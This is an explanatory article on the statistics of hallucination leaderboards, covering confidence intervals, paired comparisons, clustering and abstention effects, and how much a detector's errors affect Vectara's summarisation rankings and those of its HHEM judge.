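# Statistical uncertainty and unstable rankings in published hallucination leaderboards

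## What hallucination leaderboards report and how to read an error bar

A hallucination leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models by how often they state things that are false or that go beyond a text they had to rely on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not they have the facts, and researchers call a confident but unfounded statement a hallucination. Companies consult these tables when choosing a model for work in which an invented fact would cause serious problems, and developers cite them when they launch new models. The table reports each model's hallucination rate, which is the share of scored outputs that the test marks as false or unsupported. Neighbouring models often differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so it matters how much the rate would change if someone reran the test with different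 questions or a different grader.

### From test item to percentage

The publisher of a leaderboard collects test items, such as articles to summarise or factual questions to answer. It puts each item in a prompt, the written instruction for the model, and records the model's output. A judge then decides whether each output contains a hallucination. Reading thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so the judge is usually a classifier (a model built for this one decision) or a general language model with grading instructions. Finally, the publisher divides the number of outputs that failed by the number it scored.

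In a grounded task, such as summarising articles for Vectara's leaderboard, the model must use only the text supplied with the prompt. The judge compares the output with that text and counts even a true statement against the model if the text does not support it. In a closed-book task, such as AA-Omniscience, the model answers from memory, without documents or search, and the judge needs a reference answer to compare with. A model can answer accurately from memory and still add unsupported details to a summary, so a high rank on one kind of leaderboard does not guarantee a high rank on the other.

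The final division also involves choices that the percentage does not show. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of code-writing models that recommend nonexistent software packages, reports both the share of all package mentions that were invented and the share of all outputs with at least one invented package. Depending on the model, between 1.27% and 31.51% of outputs were refusals or contained no usable code. These outputs mention no packages, so they do not affect the first rate, but they still count as outputs and so lower the second. A model can therefore improve its second rate simply by refusing more often. Declining to answer or admitting ignorance is called abstention. The answer rate is the share of items on which the model produces something the judge can score.

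### Chance error and systematic error

Changing any step in this process would change the rate. A different set of articles would contain more or fewer of the passages that lead a given model to hallucinate. The judge makes mistakes. Rewording the prompt can change what the model writes, even if the meaning stays the same. Most models also choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by the sampling temperature, so the same prompt can produce an accurate answer on one run and a false one on the next.

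*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) varied several of these links on one grounded task. It compared a system of five cooperating agents with simpler systems on 100 questions about Korean regional policy reports. The five-agent system led the basic one in correctness by 0.060, with an interval from −0.080 to +0.200, when the judge also saw a record of the system's working. It trailed by 0.010 when the judge saw only the answers, and by 0.118 when a different language model wrote them. In a separate check, some grades changed when the researchers hid part of the working record from the judge, although the answers stayed the same.

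Adding test items reduces chance error but not systematic error. Chance error raises the measured rate in one test and lowers it in another, so it averages out over many items. It includes the luck of which items the publisher picked and the randomness in the model's wording. Systematic error shifts the rate in the same direction every time. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound summaries, a model that never hallucinates will score about 2% whether the test has a thousand articles or a million. Prompt wording also causes systematic error in a test with a single prompt, because every item uses the same wording.

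A systematic error distorts a ranking least when it affects all models equally, but often it doesn't. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares a base model with versions fine-tuned on financial text. In one category of error, the detector counted the base model's faithful paraphrases as hallucinations. This raised the base model's measured hallucination rate to about that of a fine-tuned version, although the two models behaved quite differently. Adding more test items would have made the estimates more precise without removing this error.

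An error bar describes chance error, and often only part of it. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect hallucinations, is unusually explicit about this. Its 95% intervals come from resampling examples from the existing test set, without generating new answers or repeating the annotation, so they cover only the uncertainty due to the test set's finite size.

### The standard error of a rate

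The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a rate p measured on n independent items it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose the judge flags 50 summaries out of 1,000. Then p is 0.05 and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p, from 3.6% to 6.4%. The 95% means that if many people repeated the test on fresh items and each built an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many items.

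The formula is old, but its regular use on language models is recent. In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) found by simulation that variation in the responses to an item, on top of variation between items, strongly affects whether a gap between two systems looks real. The usual starting point today is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), in which Evan Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, proposed treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a large, unseen population of similar questions, and printing the standard error beneath every score. His other recommendations, discussed below in this order, concern comparisons, grouped questions, repeated answers and the size of the test.

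### Rates near zero

The 1.96 method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped (normal) curve. The curve fits badly when the rate is near zero. For example, 2 hallucinations in 200 items give a rate of 1% and a standard error of 0.7 points, so the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no hallucinations in 100 items, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 0%, even though 100 items cannot show that the model never hallucinates.

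The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It collects every possible true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, and for each candidate it uses the standard error which that candidate implies, instead of the one from the sample. With z = 1.96 for 95%, the algebra gives

centre = ( p + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

half-width = z / ( 1 + z²/n ) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

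For a model with 2 failures in 200 outputs, the interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. For one with no failures in 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%, so such a model could still hallucinate once in every 30 outputs.

On small tests, intervals from the normal recipe contain the true rate less often than they should. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the shortfall in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem, and LLM evals are tests of large language models). They used simulated results so that the true rate was known. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then counted how often intervals built by several methods contained the true rate. At 100 items, the normal recipe's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap,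 a popular method that resamples the observed results, also fell short. Wilson intervals came close to 95%, as did simple Bayesian intervals, which start from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. For comparing two models on the same small test, only the Bayesian intervals remained reliable.

A shortfall of 2.5 points may look harmless. But the simulated rates ranged over the whole scale, whereas a good model's hallucination rate on a grounded task can sit near the bottom of it, where the recipe is weakest. If the true rate is 2% and the test has 200 items, an exact binomial calculation puts the coverage at about 91%. Nearly all the misses fall on one side: the interval lies wholly below the true rate, and the model looks safer than it is. (The Wilson interval manages 93% in this case, and errs mostly in the other direction.)

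Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal-approximation interval for tests with thousands of items, but they do not name a sample size at which it becomes safe. When the observed failure rate is near zero, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the interval is safe than the number of items. Bowyer and colleagues note that the interval extends below zero when the observed rate is under 1/(1 + n/z²). On a test of any reasonable size, this happens with one to three failures, whether n is 200 or 20,000.

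### Comparing two models

A rank depends on differences. Suppose model A fails on 50 of 1,000 items and model B on 70, so that their rates are 5% and 7%. If the rates came from separate sets of items, their chance errors would be independent, and the standard error of the difference would be

SE(difference) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

Standard errors of 0.69 and 0.81 points give a standard error of 1.06 points for the gap between the two models. The 2-point gap then has a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.1 points. Because this interval includes zero, the gap is not statistically significant by the usual convention, and chance alone could fairly easily produce it. The interval also includes a gap of 4 points, so the result is far from showing that the models are equally good.

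Two models can differ significantly even when their separate error bars overlap, though many readers treat overlap as a tie. This can happen even when the rates are independent. If B fails on 75 items instead of 70, its interval runs from 5.9% to 9.1% and A's still reaches up to 6.4%, so the bars overlap. But the gap of 2.5 points has a standard error of 1.08 points and an interval from 0.4 to 4.6, which excludes zero. Requiring the bars to separate amounts to adding the two standard errors, as though A's rate always came out too high when B's came out too low, both by the full amount. The standard error of the gap between independent rates is smaller than that sum. When the two models have equal standard errors, the bars separate only at a gap of 3.9 times that standard error, while 2.8 times is enough for significance.

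On a leaderboard the models normally face the same items, and this allows a much sharper comparison. Here is one way the 50 failures of A and the 70 of B might fall:

| | B sound | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | 910 | 40 |
| A fails | 20 | 30 |

The 940 items on which both models did well or both failed carry no information about which is better. What remains is b, the 40 items on which only B fails, and c, the 20 on which only A fails. If the models were equally good, each of these 60 items would be a fair coin toss between them. The paired comparison, which statisticians know as McNemar's test, therefore computes

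z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and counts anything beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant. Here z is 20/√60, or 2.6. The same two percentages gave only 1.9 by the unpaired formula. The improvement comes entirely from the 30 failures that A and B share. Had their failures been unrelated, they would have shared only three or four, and the paired test would have given 1.9 as well.

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, which is why Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in error and recommends it wherever item-level results exist. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the benefit for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. The gap between two models scoring near 50% must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and about 8 in a paired one. If the evaluator also averages over many answers per question,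 2 to 4 points can be enough.

When b and c are small, the z formula is a rough approximation. If 8 items go against B and 2 against A, z is 1.9, which gives a probability of about 6% that equal models would split so unevenly. The exact coin-toss calculation gives 11%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that switches to the exact calculation when the models differ on fewer than 25 items, which is common when hallucinations are rare.

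Chandrahas also reanalysed a published table of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, and some of that many comparisons will look significant by chance, so Chandrahas used a stricter threshold for significance. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, did not meet it, even though MMLU is far larger than most tests. The item-level results were not public, so Chandrahas had to use the unpaired method. A paired method might have separated some of these models, but a reader cannot work out b and c from two percentages alone.

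### Grouped items, repeated answers and the size of the test

All these formulas assume independent items, and many tests break that assumption. If a test asks ten questions about each document, a document that the model handles badly produces several failures together. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how closely results within a group resemble one another. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for Anthropic's models, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The ratio of the two variances, called the design effect, is about 9, so the 9,622 questions gave roughly the precision of a thousand independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%, so the correction has to be calculated from each test's own data. Bowyer and colleagues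 found that clustered intervals also miss their nominal coverage on small tests.

An invented example in Miller's article shows how these details can change the conclusion. One model leads another by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but trails by 3.1 points on a coding test and by 2.7 on a multilingual one. After pairing and clustering, only the first model's lead in mathematics is significant, although a casual reader would prefer the second model because it wins two of the three tests by larger margins. The coding test has only 164 questions, and the multilingual test asks the same 250 questions in each of ten languages.

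Miller also splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of test questions and one from the randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question several times and averaging the results shrinks only the second part. If question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. When the answer is a single word, evaluators can skip the sampling and use the probability that the model assigns to the correct word.

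Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature instead, because this changes the behaviour under test and may not reduce the error. For example, suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers cannot reduce that variance.

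The last recommendation is to calculate, before running a test, the smallest gap it could detect. Under assumptions that Miller calls fictional but reasonable, detecting a 3-point gap four times out of five takes 969 independent questions, so Miller advises that new tests contain at least 1,000. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. If two models disagree on 6% of questions, as A and B did above, Miller's formula gives about 4,700 questions to detect a one-point gap and about 19,000 to detect a half-point gap.

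### Does a fixed test set have sampling error?

One could object that the items on a leaderboard are not a random sample. The publisher chose them once, and every model faces the same ones. If A fails on 50 of the 1,000 items and B fails on 70, then A did better on those items, and it is not obvious where sampling error would come from.

In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) says the fixed set is the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, such as when reporting performance on a published test, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection. A repeat of the test would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not noise. In the extreme case where a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its score is exactly 50%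 on every repeat, but the ordinary formula would give a standard error of 1.6 points for 1,000 items.

The objection is therefore correct for someone who cares only about those items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

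Wang gives an example of how that happens. Model A answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. B is certainly better on these questions. But if a model has an even chance of answering each newly drawn question correctly, its score will vary by about 5 correct answers from one set of 100 to the next, so B's lead of two could easily be due to which questions were drawn. Wang allows for cases where the particular questions are what matters, such as a driving theory test with a published question list, or a famous open problem.

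Hallucination leaderboards are seldom such a case. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters doesn't care about the leaderboard's own articles. It uses the rank to predict how the model will do on letters that haven't been written yet, so the choice of articles is again a source of error.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much an error bar depends on whether it describes performance on the tested problems or on new ones. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 results as independent gives an interval about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems, and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so the extra runs mostly repeated the first result. With intervals suited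 to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking could not be distinguished.

The score is inexact even for a reader who cares only about the fixed items, because the model's outputs vary from run to run, the judge makes mistakes, and the prompt is one of many possible wordings. Zhou and colleagues add that run-to-run variation cannot be estimated from a single run per problem.

The forecast reading has its own weakness because it treats the items as a random sample of the work to come. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a website and concede that calling them a random draw is an idealisation. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that test prompts are generally not a random sample of real use, and that the relevant mix of tasks depends on who is using the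 model. For the hospital, the standard error is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of the uncertainty than a full one. It covers the chance variation from drawing these articles rather than similar ones, but not the differences between articles and discharge letters.

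## Vectara's summarisation leaderboard: what a gap of 0.2 points means

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has published a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. It tests models on summarising articles, as a stand-in for products in which a language model writes answers from search results. In the March 2026 table, the hallucination rate was 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and 3.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A buyer who prefers GPT-5.4 nano for its lower rate is relying on a difference of about 15 articles out of 7,731.

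### From article to rate

Vectara sends every model the same private articles with the same prompt, which requires the model to use only the article, draw no inferences, and keep the summary within 20% of the article's length. If the article is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed refusal sentence. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a detector that Vectara built and sells, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A summary that scores 0.49 therefore counts the same as one that scores 0.01, and a summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as one with five.

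The hallucination rate covers only the articles that the model summarised, so it excludes refusals. The leaderboard lists the answer rate and average summary length separately. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the project from May 2026, lists the detector as HHEM-2.3 and the article lengths as 50 to 24,000 words. The detector makes mistakes. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the open version of an earlier release averaged only 65.8% balanced accuracy on whole summaries, where guessing would score 50%. The calculations in this section assume that the detector's verdicts are correct, so they give the minimum uncertainty.

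### The first thousand articles

The original test had 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, reported a median length of about 217 words. A quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer, which gives a model few chances to make a mistake.

In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard*, the top 15 models all had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.5%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was second with 0.7%, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high was among those just behind with 0.8%.

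The number of articles separating those two depends on the denominator, and Vectara's description of the denominator doesn't fit its table. Vectara says it calculated the rates from the 831 documents, out of 1,000, that every model summarised. But the table gives Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, a rate of 0.9%, which no whole number of failures in 831 can produce, since seven would round to 0.8% and eight to 1.0%. GPT-4o's 1.5% is impossible for the same reason. Both models answered every article, so their denominator was most likely the full 1,000.

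On that reading, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on seven articles and o3-mini-high on eight. The Wilson intervals are 0.3% to 1.4% for the first and 0.4% to 1.6% for the second, and would be slightly wider with 831 articles. A paired comparison would not make a one-article lead significant. Even if the models agreed on the other 999 articles, the test would rest on a single disagreement, which could favour either model equally by chance. In the exact version of the test, a lead must be at least six articles to be significant, and six is enough only if the leader never fails where the other model succeeds. On 1,000 articles, no gap below 0.6 points could therefore be significant, whatever the item-level results were.

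### The larger set of November 2025

Vectara gave this clustering at the top as a reason for replacing the test in November 2025. The new set has 7,731 articles, of which Vectara classes 3,792 as low complexity and 3,939 as high. The articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and are up to 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). One of Vectara's examples of a hard article is a page from a chip manual explaining which pins determine the order of boot modes.

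The larger number of articles makes a score less likely to be due to chance, as Vectara argues, but the standard error for the leading models fell only from about 0.26 points to 0.20. Nearly eight times as many articles would have cut it by a factor of 2.8 if the rates had stayed the same. The rates rose from 0.7% to 3.3%, however, and the higher rate has a larger standard error for the same number of articles.

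The new test separates models better mainly because their scores are more spread out. Among the models that Vectara tested in November, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, while Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. The standard errors are only a few tenths of a point, so chance can't explain that difference. Models next to each other in the ranking can still have scores as close as on the old test.

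Vectara also publishes hallucination rates by field, which a hospital or law firm might consult first. The 7,731 articles cover ten fields, with an average of about 770 articles each. At rates near 3%, an unpaired comparison of two models in a field of that size would need a gap of about 1.7 points to reach significance, compared with 0.55 points on the full set.

### GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

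If both models answered practically every article, a rate of 3.1% corresponds to about 240 failures and a rate of 3.3% to about 255. The standard errors of the two rates are 0.197 and 0.203 points, which gives

SE(difference) = √( 0.197² + 0.203² ) = 0.28 points

The 95% interval for the 0.2-point gap therefore runs from GPT-5.4 nano being 0.35 points worse to it being 0.75 points better.

A paired comparison might do better. If b counts the articles on which only Gemini fails and c those on which only GPT fails, the difference b − c is 0.2% of 7,731, or about 15.5. For z to reach 1.96, the total b + c can be no larger than

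( 15.5 / 1.96 )² ≈ 62

The two models would have to receive different verdicts on at most about 62 articles, or 0.8% of the set. Since each fails on about 250, nearly all their failures would have to be on the same articles:

| Failures in common | Articles with different verdicts | z |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (expected if failures were unrelated) | 479 | 0.7 |
| 120 (half of GPT's failures) | 255 | 1.0 |
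| 180 (three quarters) | 135 | 1.3 |
| 217 (nine tenths) | 61 | 2.0 |

An overlap of nine tenths seems unlikely for models from different companies. Some articles are hard for every model, but a verdict also depends on which details a model includes and how it phrases them, and two models will often make different choices for the same article. With a more ordinary overlap of one half, the result is about what we would expect from two equally good models.

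The lead of 15.5 articles is itself uncertain because the published rates are rounded. A rate of 3.1% could mean 236 to 243 failures, and a rate of 3.3% could mean 252 to 258, so the actual lead is between 9 and 22 articles. A lead of 9 would be significant only if the models differed on at most 21 articles, whereas a lead of 22 would be significant if they differed on up to 126. A second decimal place would settle the size of the lead, but it would make the rates look more precise than they are.

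Readers cannot check the overlap because Vectara's table gives totals for each model but no paired counts, and the articles are private. DEV.co attributes the secrecy to a concern about overfitting, in which developers tune their models to a public test. For the old test, Vectara posted the models' summaries as a file on its *Hallucination-evaluation-leaderboard* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, so an outsider could run a detector on them and count the disagreements. If Vectara published each model's pass or fail on each article in the new test, identifying the articles only by anonymous numbers, readers could count the disagreements there too without seeing the articles.

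Larger gaps can be assessed without the missing counts. Another model in the March 2026 table has a rate of 1.8%, which is 1.3 points, or about 100 articles, below GPT-5.4 nano. The standard error of that difference is 0.25 points, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.8 points. Even if the two models had no failures in common, the least favourable case for the paired test, they would differ on about 380 articles and z would be 5.2.

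The lead would also remain significant with considerable grouping among the articles. Vectara describes its articles as segments of text, and several could come from the same manual or report. This grouping would have to multiply the variance by about seven to make the 1.3-point gap insignificant. Miller's reading test had a design effect of nine, but it had about 16 questions per passage, whereas Vectara asks for one summary per article.

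### Articles that a model does not summarise

The calculation for GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite assumed that both models gave answers for nearly every article, but some other models in the March 2026 table did not. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an answer rate of 80.7%, so its hallucination rate leaves out about 1,490 articles. Snowflake Arctic had an answer rate of 62.7%, so its hallucination rate leaves out about 2,880.

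The missing articles probably aren't a random selection, so leaving them out may bias the rate as well as make it less precise. Vectara found that hallucination rates rise with the length and complexity of the article, and both are also plausible reasons for a model to give no usable summary. A model that skips the hardest fifth of the articles is then compared with models that attempted them. Suppose that a model with Phi-4's answer rate fails on 3.3% of the articles it summarises, the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and would have failed on 10% of those it skipped. Its rate on the whole set would be 4.6%, but the table would show both models at 3.3%.

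Nobody knows what the model would have written for the skipped articles, but the possibilities have limits. If a is the answer rate and r the measured hallucination rate, the rate on the full set lies between

a × r (every missing summary would have been sound)

and

a × r + (1 − a) (every missing summary would have failed)

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, placed sixth in the August 2025 table, with a hallucination rate of 1.1% and an answer rate of 89.5%. It failed on 10 of 895 summaries, and 105 articles had no summary. If it had summarised all 105 without a failure, its rate on the full 1,000 articles would be 1.0%, and it would still be sixth. If it had failed on all 105, its rate would be 11.5%, which is worse than that of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

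The worst case is far-fetched, because no good model would fail on all 105 skipped articles. But just five more failures would have brought Kimi K2 level with GPT-4o, which was fifteenth and had answered everything. That is a failure rate of just under 5% on the skipped articles, which is not an extreme assumption if those articles were harder than average.

The two bounds differ by the share of missing answers, whatever the measured rate. The difference is 19.3 points for Phi-4 and 37.3 for Snowflake Arctic, so neither model's rank among rivals a few tenths of a point apart means much without further assumptions. For its November chart of the top 25 models, Vectara required an answer rate of at least 95%. This removes the worst cases, but a model at the threshold still lacks answers for 387 articles, 25 times the lead of GPT-5.4 nano over Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Even a model with an answer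 rate of 99.8% lacks answers for 15 articles, which is as many as that lead.

An alternative is to score models only on the articles that all of them summarised, as Vectara described doing in the November 2023 edition of its *Hallucination Leaderboard*. All models are then scored on the same articles, but an article is dropped for every model if just one declines to summarise it, and the articles that remain may be the easy ones. In that edition, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied at 3.0%. Both had summarised all the documents, and on the full set GPT-4 Turbo was about 0.3 points worse. The filter hid this difference, but it amounts to about three articles in 1,000, which is within the range of chance. When only two models are of interest, comparing them on the articles that both summarised, with bounds for the rest, loses less information.

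### Short and long summaries

A model can avoid hallucinations by refusing or by writing less. Because one unsupported detail fails the whole summary, a longer summary gives a model more chances to fail. If errors were spread evenly over the words, a model that fails on 3% of its 60-word summaries would fail on about 5% of 100-word ones. That difference is ten times the gap between GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

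The lengths in the August 2025 table vary by more than this. Google's Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words and Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 202. Among the first 15 models, the range was 58 to 96. Length doesn't determine the rate, since GPT-5 with high reasoning effort wrote the longest summaries of those 15 and failed on 1.4%, while Flan-T5-large failed on 18.3%. But when two models are nearly tied and one writes summaries 50% longer than the other's, the shorter summaries may explain the lead. Vectara acknowledges that, in the extreme case, a program that copied sentences from the article would have no hallucinations. The company measures consistency with the source and leaves the quality of the summary to other tests.

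### Which models changed places

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 44th in Vectara's August 2025 table, with a hallucination rate of 2.9%. Three months later it led the chart with 3.3%. Part of this climb came from Vectara dropping models that it considered no longer in broad use, since a model moves up when those above it are removed, whatever its hallucination rate.

Comparing pairs of models that appear in both tests avoids this problem. On the old articles, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a hallucination rate of 2.4% and hallucinated on about five fewer articles than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That difference is too small to be significant, however the two models' errors overlapped. On the new articles, gpt-oss-120b had a rate above 10% and was behind Flash-Lite by more than 16 standard errors, which is enough to settle their order on the new task.

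GPT-5's results are more troubling. With high reasoning effort, it had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on the old articles, 1.5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a significant difference (z = 2.3 without pairing). Vectara reports a rate above 10% for GPT-5 on the new articles, but its account of the results does not give the reasoning effort. The setting matters because GPT-5 with minimal effort had a rate of 4.9% on the old articles. If the new figure also comes from high effort, GPT-5 did significantly better than Flash-Lite on the old articles and significantly worse on the new ones. Chance in the choice of articles would then explain the reversal poorly, and it is more likely that the two tests measure different things.

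Vectara changed at least three of those things at once. The articles became longer and harder. Within the new set, hallucination rates are higher for complex articles and for long ones, though all the summaries had the same prompt and detector. This is direct evidence that the articles contribute to the higher rates, but it doesn't show how much of the reordering they explain.

The prompt changed too. The old one asked for a concise summary that covered the core information and set no limit on length. The new one limits the summary to 20% of the article's length, which would have allowed 43 words for the median article in the old set. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 65 words across that set. The new prompt also forbids inference and gives the model a seven-word sentence to use if it declines. According to Tamber and colleagues, Vectara used to treat replies of five words or fewer as refusals, so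 either that rule changed as well or some refusals now count as summaries.

The third change was to the detector. In August 2025 Vectara named the commercial version of HHEM-2.1 as its judge, although Tamber and colleagues had named the open version a few months earlier. By May 2026 the judge was HHEM-2.3. If a new detector is stricter about a kind of detail that some models add more often than others, it can reorder the models even when every summary stays the same.

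The published rates are not enough to determine how much each of these causes contributed to the reordering, but Vectara could find out with two fairly easy experiments. It could run HHEM-2.3 on the stored summaries from the old test, which would isolate the effect of the detector. It could then give the old articles to the same models with the new prompt. Any remaining difference between the old and new rankings would come from the articles, apart from the chance variation in any single run.

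## Vectara's judges: how classification errors change rates and ranks

None of the intervals calculated so far for Vectara's leaderboard account for the detector's mistakes. The leading models fail on only 2% or 3% of their summaries, so even if the detector has a low error rate, false alarms can make up nearly half of the summaries that count against a model.

### How HHEM scores a summary

HHEM is a small classifier that gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. The open version 2.1 has 110 million parameters and runs on an ordinary desktop computer. Vectara trained the first version to recognise when one sentence follows from another, then trained it further on data annotated for factual consistency.

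Examples on Vectara's model page show that the score measures whether the source supports the summary, not whether the summary is true. A summary that names Paris as the capital of France scores 0.01 when the source says the capital is Berlin. A source can also support a summary without the summary supporting the source. "I am in United States" scores 0.65 when the source is "I am in California", and the reverse scores 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 classifies all three examples correctly, but 0.65 is not far above it for a statement that follows directly from the source.

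Two versions of Vectara's judge can give the same text opposite classifications. *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara's announcement of that version, includes a summary of a short text about the film *Boyhood*. The summary names a director and writers whom the source never mentions. It scored 0.98 with HHEM-1.0 and 0.26 with HHEM-2.1, so it would have passed on the original leaderboard and failed on the next one.

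### Accuracy by version

Vectara publishes each version's sensitivity (which it calls "recall") and balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so specificity is twice the balanced accuracy minus the sensitivity. The table below uses this formula to calculate specificity from the results on the model's page and in Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, which compares its open and commercial detectors. RAGTruth is a collection of model outputs in which people marked the hallucinations. MeetingBank here means human-checked summaries of meetings, split at a source length of 4,608 characters.

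| Version | Test data | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | RAGTruth summaries | 9.3% | 97.4% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | RAGTruth summaries | 31.9% | 97.0% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | MeetingBank, shorter sources | 34.5% | 92.4% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | MeetingBank, longer sources | 66.8% | 90.4% |
| HHEM-2.3 | MeetingBank, shorter sources | 58.6% | 97.2% |
| HHEM-2.3 | MeetingBank, longer sources | 73.2% | 98.8% |

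The early versions missed most hallucinations in RAGTruth summaries, even though the training data for HHEM-2.1-Open included part of RAGTruth, according to Tamber and colleagues. HHEM-2.3, the leaderboard's current judge, caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinations in RAGTruth summaries at every source length that Vectara tried. It still missed between a quarter and two fifths of the hallucinations in the meeting summaries.

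These tests did not use the leaderboard's own articles, and a judge's accuracy can change a lot from one dataset to another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of paired answers. Llama 3.3 70B placed fifth on one set of human judgments and twentieth on another. They also warn against relying on raw agreement with people, which includes agreement by chance. This problem is severe in hallucination detection because, if 4% of summaries contain a hallucination, a judge that passes every summary agrees with people 96% of the time.

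Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM-2.3 through its platform but does not release the model, and its posts about the detector and the new leaderboard end by inviting readers to try its products. HHEM has also graded Vectara's own language model on the leaderboard. Vectara's interest in the results is a good reason to want independent tests of HHEM-2.3, although its researchers helped write two studies, FaithBench and FaithJudge, that exposed the weaknesses of earlier versions.

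### FaithBench: summaries on which detectors disagree

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected human labels for the cases that automatic detectors find hardest. They ran five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, on summaries by ten language models from Vectara's leaderboard. They kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing articles with garbled or specialised text, they had 66 articles and 660 summaries.

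Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the doubtful passages in each summary. They labelled a passage "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or added something that was neither supported nor true. They labelled it "benign" if the article did not support it but common knowledge or logic did, so that a reader would accept it, and "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree about it. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its passages, and "questionable" counted as worse than "benign".

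The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. The commercial HHEM-2.1 reached 55.7% and the open version 51.4%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

These scores understate the detectors' accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the selection removed the cases on which all detectors agree, and most of those are easy. The selection also limits the detectors' average score. When five detectors split three to two, only two or three can be right, so their average accuracy on that summary is 40% or 60%. If one summary in ten is this hard, a detector that is right on 55% of the hard ones and 95% of the others is right on 91% overall. As expected, Tamber and colleagues found that HHEM-2.1-Open had a lower balanced accuracy on FaithBench (52.6%) than on RAGTruth summaries (64.4%) or on AggreFact, a set of summaries by older models (76.6%).

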